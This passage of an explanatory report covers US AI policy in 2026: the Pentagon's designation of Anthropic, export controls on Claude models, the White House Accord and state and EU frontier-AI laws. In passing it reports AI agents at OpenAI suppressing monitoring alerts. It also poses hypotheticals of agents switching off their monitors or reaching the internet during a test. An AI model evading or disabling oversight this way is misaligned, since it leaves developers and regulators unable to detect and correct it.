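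The majority's reading of FASCSA fits the wording, but the Pentagon could use the same reasoning to exclude any major AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words indicated narrower threats.

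On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

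Until then, both rulings stand. Contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon but can use it for other customers. Lin's permanent injunction remains in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, so civilian agencies may use Claude again. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that Michael insisted in early September, after Lin's ruling, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He was right, because Lin had no power over the FASCSA designation.

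### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which the company had just launched, and Mythos 5, a more advanced model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so American customers lost access too.

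Commerce did not publish the order or its legal basis. The most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under that law, Commerce can privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. It often sends such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China. Export rules can also apply inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

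The method was familiar, but Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented. Overnight, the order barred every foreign national from accessing two models that had been under no export controls. Read literally, it would apply to any foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff.

The government's reasons are known mainly from Anthropic. The company said officials were worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. It said the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. A jailbreak that let anyone use a powerful hacking tool would be serious, but a ban on foreigners is an odd remedy because Americans can jailbreak a model too. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. No public evidence confirms this, and Commerce's secrecy made it hard to rule out.

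Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The suspension ended after 18 days. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic announced this the same day, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, and began restoring access on 1 July.

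RANE (2026) reported a slight change in the restored Fable 5, which would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic may have tightened its safeguards to satisfy Commerce and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. To avoid a similar order, other companies would need to know what Commerce had asked for.

Michael, who is also vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He also claimed that the executive has many other tools. Cato suggests that this is jawboning, because companies that negotiate "voluntary" commitments know that officials may penalise them if they refuse. Its analysts also complain that the Accord, the voluntary agreement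 that Anthropic and five other companies signed in September, leaves the government's sanctions undefined.

Michael's word "cooperate" describes how a company behaves towards officials, not how dangerous its model is. A developer can test a model for jailbreaks before release, but has no comparable way to find out whether officials will consider the company cooperative.

A company could challenge these controls in court by arguing that the government was punishing its speech, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon. Cato therefore goes too far when it argues that a company cannot challenge them because the government need not publish its reasons. But a company could not rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, because Congress has exempted decisions under the export control law from it. Lin relied partly on that act when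 she struck down the Section 3252 designation.

### What a customer may do and what only a regulator may do

Hegseth's central argument was that elected leaders, "not unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. This is a strong argument. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, which its founders and trustees choose. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can amend it, and many people who share Amodei's concerns would prefer Congress to decide. The military also needs to know that its equipment will work. In May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

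All this justifies the Pentagon in rejecting Anthropic's terms, but not in punishing Anthropic for offering them. Amodei had conceded that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and offered to help it stop using Claude. Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that a department that distrusted Claude could simply stop buying it. Swingle replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, but the Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to remove Claude.

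The table separates the steps that any large customer could take from those that depend on the state's power.

| What officials did or threatened | Could a private customer do it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Insist on "all lawful uses" and reject suppliers that refuse | Yes | Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers |
| Keep Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon | Yes, through its contracts | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under FASCSA |
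| Officially designate Anthropic a national security risk | No | The D.C. Circuit upheld one designation and Lin struck down the other |
| Ban contractors from all business with Anthropic | Not by order | Lin ruled that Hegseth had exceeded his authority |
| Compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | No | Hegseth threatened this but did not do it |
| Require a licence before foreigners can use a model | No | Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days |

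The ban on all business with Anthropic went furthest beyond a customer's role. A company that maintained the Pentagon's lorries could have lost its contract for using Claude to answer another client's emails. At a hearing before Lin, the government's lawyer agreed that a ban that broad would be closer to regulation than to contracting, according to Lawfare's live notes. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of the Pentagon contract.

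A private firm can drop a supplier for criticising its chief executive, but since 1996 the Supreme Court has applied the First Amendment to governments that end contracts in retaliation for speech. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not say yes or no.

The term "jawboning" fits some parts of the dispute better than others, though critics often apply it to the whole affair. Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February was jawboning because he threatened sanctions to demand a contract term. The designation fits the term less well because it was a formal order under a statute, and Anthropic could challenge it. The company saw Michael's memo only after it sued, and his mistake about its access to deployed models then came to light.

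Michael has acted as both customer and regulator. He negotiated the contract, wrote the memo that justified the designation and now speaks publicly about when the government might use export controls. The United States has no science and technology ministry to handle AI policy separately from military purchasing. A company negotiating a contract with Michael therefore has to consider what he might recommend if it refuses his terms.

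## The White House Accord and its board committees

On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Trump told federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed four days after the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon continue excluding the company. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and others attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

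The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that he praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The Accord goes unusually far into commercial governance for a voluntary document by asking companies to set up a committee of the board. Presidents seldom ask for this, though they have often asked companies to make safer products.

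### The four layers

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls** to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
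2. **An internal team** with the authority to check that the controls work and to see that the company fixes any faults.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** to assess independently whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** to oversee the arrangement, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose an AI agent in a test finds a way onto the internet. A monitor, the first layer, should raise the alarm. The internal team, and then the outside auditor, should already have checked that the alarm works. The board committee gets reports directly from all three. OpenAI's directors had no such channel in 2023, when much of what they knew about safety reviews came from Sam Altman.

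Some of the companies had parts of this in place before they signed. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and the OpenAI Foundation has its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release. The Accord doesn't give its committees that power. They must "ensure" that the company fixes a fault, but the company can release a model months before fixing it.

### What the page leaves out

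The Accord does not define "independent". Under stock exchange rules, a director who works for the company or earns substantial fees from it is not independent. Even by that standard, independence would mean little at Meta, where Zuckerberg can replace any director. At OpenAI, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and it is unclear whether it counts as a committee of "the board" or whether the operating company needs its own.

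There is also no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out. Each company chooses its own evaluator and presumably pays the bill, so two companies could take very different tests and both announce that they had passed. The Cato Institute prefers this to government-licensed auditors because licensing tends to be slow and rigid, which is a fair concern when tests go out of date within months. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Accountants face the same temptation, so American law requires those who audit listed companies to follow common standards and submit to inspections.

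The signatories did not commit to publishing the auditors' findings or sending them to the government, and the page lists no penalty for breaking a promise. Cato also asks which agency would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether a favourable audit would protect the company from prosecution. A new company that has not signed has made no promises, but Cato thinks judges might eventually treat the four layers as the normal standard of care and hold every company to it.

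The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Rivals that agree on how they will behave can break competition law, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant positive step. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories conceded that "it may make sense" over time to turn the four steps into law.

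### The secret review of models

The Accord covers AI companies themselves, while Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, covers their models. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, to design a way for developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. SOFX, a defence news site, reports that the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify, and that the Treasury leads a separate clearinghouse where agencies check software flaws and decide which to fix first.

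Accounts differ on when the 30 days end. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts back from public release, while SOFX counts back from when the developer first gives the model to trusted partners. The two dates can be far apart. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public but shared it with selected companies and banks, and in June it added 150 organisations to that group, Fortune (2026) reported. If the 30 days end at public release, everyone in such a group could have a model before the government has looked at it.

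The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, an official told Semafor, but did not plan to publish the details. A Semafor columnist observed that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, though he suspected that the government had not yet worked out many details to keep secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it. But without any published criteria, a company's directors cannot know which models the government would consider dangerous. Trump chose an intelligence agency to lead the testing, while comparable testing in Britain is led by AISI, part of the science ministry.

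### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case against Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office and is a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

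None of the four runs a civilian science agency, and scientists take part as advisers. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force decided to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and what it calls "model control and accountability" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The task force adopted its charter at the same meeting, and its own report to Trump is due 120 days later, on 12 February 2027, unless the White House extends the work. The report's subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The members are also to consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and hacks.

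That week, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". This was jawboning, because they were threatening companies over a duty to notify that their own charter treats as an open question. Michael is building the system through which companies would report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so he would be among the first to hear of mistakes at Anthropic, which he had argued was a security risk.

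When the task force began, nothing gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted. By mid-October it had at least a working group on the Accord, under Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Its leaders' descriptions of their approach are hard to reconcile. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that industry would remain the main manager of risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Kupor told CNBC that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. He suggested that auditors might report to boards while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action, as MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports. But officials can enforce a promise only if a law makes breaking it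 an offence, and Congress has not passed one for the Accord. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

### December's deadlines

On 3 December, task force members met representatives of the six signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and the White House announced the first deadlines. CNA and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) both quote the White House statement, in which the verbs vary from item to item.

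| Step | Deadline | The White House's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls on models | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Each company "will aim" to do so |

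A company that has no auditor on 1 January has missed the first deadline, but one whose committee has not met by February can say that it aimed to hold a meeting and the directors were unavailable. The weakest wording therefore applies to the committee, which is supposed to oversee the other three layers. Perhaps the companies' lawyers insisted on it because a board sets its own calendar and management cannot promise that directors will attend. That would be a reasonable concern, but a board that wanted a meeting could arrange one in eight weeks.

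The firmer promises also commit the companies to less than they appear to. A company can hire an auditor without completing an audit, so the committee may have little outside material to review at its first meeting. The roadmap is only a plan for controls that the companies said in September they would implement. The "minimum internal standards" could be a common minimum or whatever each company chooses to write down.

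### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

The most likely federal enforcer is the FTC. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and since 1983 the agency has applied a test with three parts:

- The company made a claim, left something out or behaved in a way that was likely to mislead.
- It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or did.

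The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also presumes that an explicit claim is material. That presumption helps the FTC here because few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's board committees, though a hospital or bank about to give an AI agent access to its records might well care about them.

A false statement about the present is the easy case, such as when a company announces that it has hired an auditor but has not. Promises about the future are harder, since a company can make one honestly and then fail to keep it. In privacy cases, the FTC has dealt with this by treating a company's published policy as a continuing claim about what it does, which becomes deceptive once the company does something else. The agency also enforced a voluntary scheme called Safe Harbor this way. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could use the scheme to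 declare that they followed privacy principles negotiated with the European Union. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that claimed to belong. Most were simple, because the companies had let their membership lapse and kept advertising it.

Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how the promises are worded. A judge can establish whether a company hired an auditor, but whether its controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion, and the FTC could hardly prove that a company had failed to aim at something. The December deadlines come from the White House's account of what the companies said, so a company could also object that it never made that claim to consumers. The FTC would have a much better case if the company repeated the promise on its own website or in its sales documents.

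Even a successful case would usually end without a fine. For a first deception, the FTC normally obtains an order, most often by settlement, that requires the company to stop misleading people and to undergo outside checks for 20 years. Zoom, the video-call company, accepted such an order after the FTC accused it in 2020 of overstating its encryption. It paid nothing but had to run a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. A company that breaks its order faces fines of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle a claim that it had broken a 2012 order. The FTC could thus turn a broken promise under the Accord into a binding duty, but probably not until a year or more after the model had gone on sale.

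The FTC was already looking at the industry when the companies signed. The next day, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Such investigations are normally confidential until the agency sues or settles, though it can compel companies to hand over documents in the meantime. Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, would be in an awkward position as an enforcer. He is also a vice chair of a task force whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI, and the president dismissed two of the agency's commissioners in 2025. State attorneys general can act without his permission. California's ban on deceptive practices, which Rob Bonta is already using against OpenAI, would also cover a false claim about an auditor.

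### If a company overrode its committee

Suppose that in March 2027 the outside auditor of one of the six companies finds that agents running on a new model can switch off the system that monitors them. The auditor tells the board committee, which asks for a two-month delay. A competitor is about to launch, and the chief executive releases the model the following week.

The internal team, the auditor, the directors and some executives know about the fault. The auditor has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement. When the firm that audits a listed company's accounts resigns, the company must tell the SEC within four business days and disclose any recent disagreement with the firm. But under the Accord, a safety auditor could resign in protest and the public would never hear of it. The NSA's group might have tested the model, but it looks for dangerous abilities, and this fault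 lies in the company's monitoring. Michael's reporting system is meant for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and so far nobody has broken into anything. Some state laws on reports and audits might apply. If none does, the government would most likely learn of the fault from an employee.

The committee's power depends on the company. OpenAI's SSC could halt the release, while Anthropic's committee would have to persuade a majority of the board. Meta's committee could protest, but Zuckerberg could replace its members.

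Outsiders who did find out could respond in several ways, most of them slow. The FTC or a state could sue if the company was telling customers that it followed the Accord. The SEC could act if investors had relied on the same assurance when buying shares. The Commerce Department could use export controls, as it did with Anthropic in June. Shareholders could try a Caremark claim against the directors, though ignoring a voluntary accord breaks no law. Directors would face a serious risk of liability if they knew about the fault and let the company keep advertising its compliance, because deceiving customers is illegal.

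The committee's papers would be valuable evidence in any of these cases, and in a negligence suit if agents later caused damage. This should make directors careful, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to ask for short, vague reports to the committee. The Accord has no rule about what a report must contain.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Five of the six signatories had already made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made them to President Biden in July 2023. Nvidia and seven others joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to test their models' security internally and with outsiders, share information about risks and develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

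FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review by MIT Technology Review, which found after a year that companies had made some progress on security testing and watermarks, but less on public reports about what models could do and on ways for outsiders to report problems. FedScoop also doubts whether the pledge caused the progress, since the companies had their own reasons to test their models. After Trump won the election in November 2024, sixteen months after the first companies signed, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which left it unclear which companies still felt bound.

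The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. The signatories, including xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would describe the risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. Most of the large American developers met the deadline. xAI published only a draft and didn't replace it until August. Outsiders noticed the delay because the promise had a deadline and the result was a public document.

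The Accord has also had deadlines since December, which is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. Only one of the four, the deadline for the roadmap for technical controls, comes with a promise to announce anything. The public would have to take a company's word that it had hired its auditor and convened its committee on time, or at all.

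## Laws that prescribe a company's internal controls

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require by law much of what companies only promise to do under the Accord. A company must write down how it controls the dangers of its models, follow what it has written and report certain failures to the authorities. None of these laws lets an official appoint or dismiss the people in charge.

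### The template that three states share

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the first of the state laws, in September 2025. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Google DeepMind therefore counts as large because of Alphabet's revenue, regardless of its own.

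California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

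SB 53 requires a developer's published framework to cover ten subjects. One is the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest, but the law lets the company decide what those practices are. A developer could give the final decision on safety to a board committee, a risk officer or the chief executive alone and still comply. The developer must then follow the framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

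Legislators had good reason to write the law this way, since they cannot easily draft technical rules for models that change within months, and most large developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. But this approach penalises precision. A company that promises to stop a runaway test within an hour can be fined for taking two, but it would be hard to prove that it broke a promise to respond "as appropriate". A company can also replace an inconvenient promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

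SB 53 may also increase directors' own legal risk. Delaware judges have mostly applied the Caremark standard to breaches of law, and a company that ignores its published framework now breaks California law. Directors who knew of such a breach and did nothing would have a weaker defence than before.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She thought the original bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act closely follows California's law, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) notes that California's law uses the weaker verb "approaches".

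New York also created an office to enforce the act inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The developers pay for the office, which can write further reporting rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement of who owns them. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded company need only name holders of 50% or more. New York will therefore learn more about the owners of OpenAI, while it remains private, than about those of a publicly traded company such as Alphabet.

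Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which has the same thresholds and covers the same ten subjects. It is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Two other California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate the auditors rather than the developers.

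| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and its code | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | AI auditors |
| What they must write | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework; ownership statement | The same as California; disclosure statement | Technical documentation; under the code, a framework and model reports | Verification organisations' methods; audit reports |
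| Who inside is responsible | The company decides | The company decides, but must name three contacts | The company decides, and the auditor assesses senior staff's authority | Under the code, named roles for board, executives and staff | Not prescribed |
| How fast they must report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No incident reports |
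| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Independent auditor; emergency agency; attorney general | The EU's AI Office; outside evaluators under the code | Government Operations Agency |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Loss of designation or registration |
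| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028; registry by 1 January 2029 |

The reporting duties are narrow. Even the break-in at Hugging Face may not have been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This part excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI later disclosed that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and that behaviour seems to fit this part better than the break-in does.

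The three states also differ in when the deadline starts. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers an incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin when the company learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, and New York has a similar rule. In May, OpenAI's engineers saw suspicious traffic but did not understand what it meant. In California, the company could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. Under the other two laws, a judge could ask whether a reasonable engineer would have understood the traffic.

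Few outsiders will see the reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary each year from January 2027. The state's Department of Technology has only an advisory role, recommending each year whether to update the law's definitions.

### What the EU's code expects of a board

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, covers details that the Act does not mention, such as a board's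 risk committee and a chief risk officer. Companies can choose to sign the Code and rely on it to show that they obey the Act. Those that don't sign must show this in some other way.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories must define "clear responsibilities" for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". The chapter divides the work among four roles:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board, in the code's words "the management body in its supervisory function", or to another suitable independent body.
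- **Ownership** belongs to the executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as research and product development. They assign parts of it to managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

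A company with this structure is presumed to comply. It may choose another structure, but it would have to defend the choice.

Separating the monitoring executive from research and products would make the most difference at a company dominated by one person. In 2023 OpenAI's directors relied on Sam Altman's word about safety reviews. An executive who wasn't responsible for products could have given them a second account, though the chief executive would probably have hired that person and could make the job unpleasant. The code addresses part of this problem by requiring companies to give monitoring executives enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture", for example by avoiding pay schemes that reward excessive risk and by anonymously asking staff whether they feel able to raise concerns.

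The code gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The breach deadline applies even if no one is hurt, so the code would suit the Hugging Face break-in better than the American laws do if the Act covers a model that OpenAI was still testing, which is unclear.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but the Act still applies to its models.

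### How companies' own frameworks score

The state laws enforce whatever framework a company has written, so their effect depends a good deal on what the frameworks contain. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

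Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who audits them, was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a position in detail, scoring 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning something similar.

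These marks are harsh partly because SaferAI measured the companies against a standard that its own researchers had proposed. It also scored what the companies wrote rather than what they did. A company with an excellent risk officer would score zero on that criterion if its framework never mentioned the officer, while a company that described one could score well even if everyone there ignored the officer.

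Companies could easily improve their governance. One that adopted the best governance practices found among the twelve would score 75% on governance. The gap between that score and the median is wider for governance than for any other part of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that other industries already offer models for governance, whereas some techniques for measuring AI risk do not exist yet. A company could appoint an internal auditor, for example, without waiting for new research.

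They also found that the frameworks were vague on the most important points. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who could veto a release. Several judged their risks relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could use that as a reason to lower theirs. A framework with these faults could well satisfy SB 53, which requires a company to describe its governance but sets no minimum quality for it.

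### Employees who report a danger

Employees often know about a danger months before any official does, but they may have signed contracts that forbid them to discuss it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise in writing never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

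Altman apologised, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known of the clause. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements could discourage staff from speaking to regulators.

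In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

SB 53 partly addresses this argument. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe even if nobody has broken the law. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior in the company, and the company may not punish them or enforce a contract that prevents such reports. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

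Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who uses it gets a monthly update, and the company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. Ilya Sutskever had to improvise such a channel for his 2023 memo about Altman. Quarterly reporting makes it harder for directors to claim later that they were unaware of the reports.

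SB 53's whistleblower protection leaves out many people. An engineer who notices a danger in someone else's project may not be a "covered employee" and would then have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Contractors are not clearly covered either, and SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist. Illinois's law imposes stronger internal reporting duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

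The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, and lets them report directly to the authorities. They can speak publicly if the authorities fail to act or if the public faces imminent danger. But the directive doesn't protect people who warn about risks that break no law. It also works through the national laws of EU countries, so an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco would have trouble using it against the company. Such an engineer could still send information through the anonymous online channel that the AI Office has run since November 2025.

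### What an independent auditor could add

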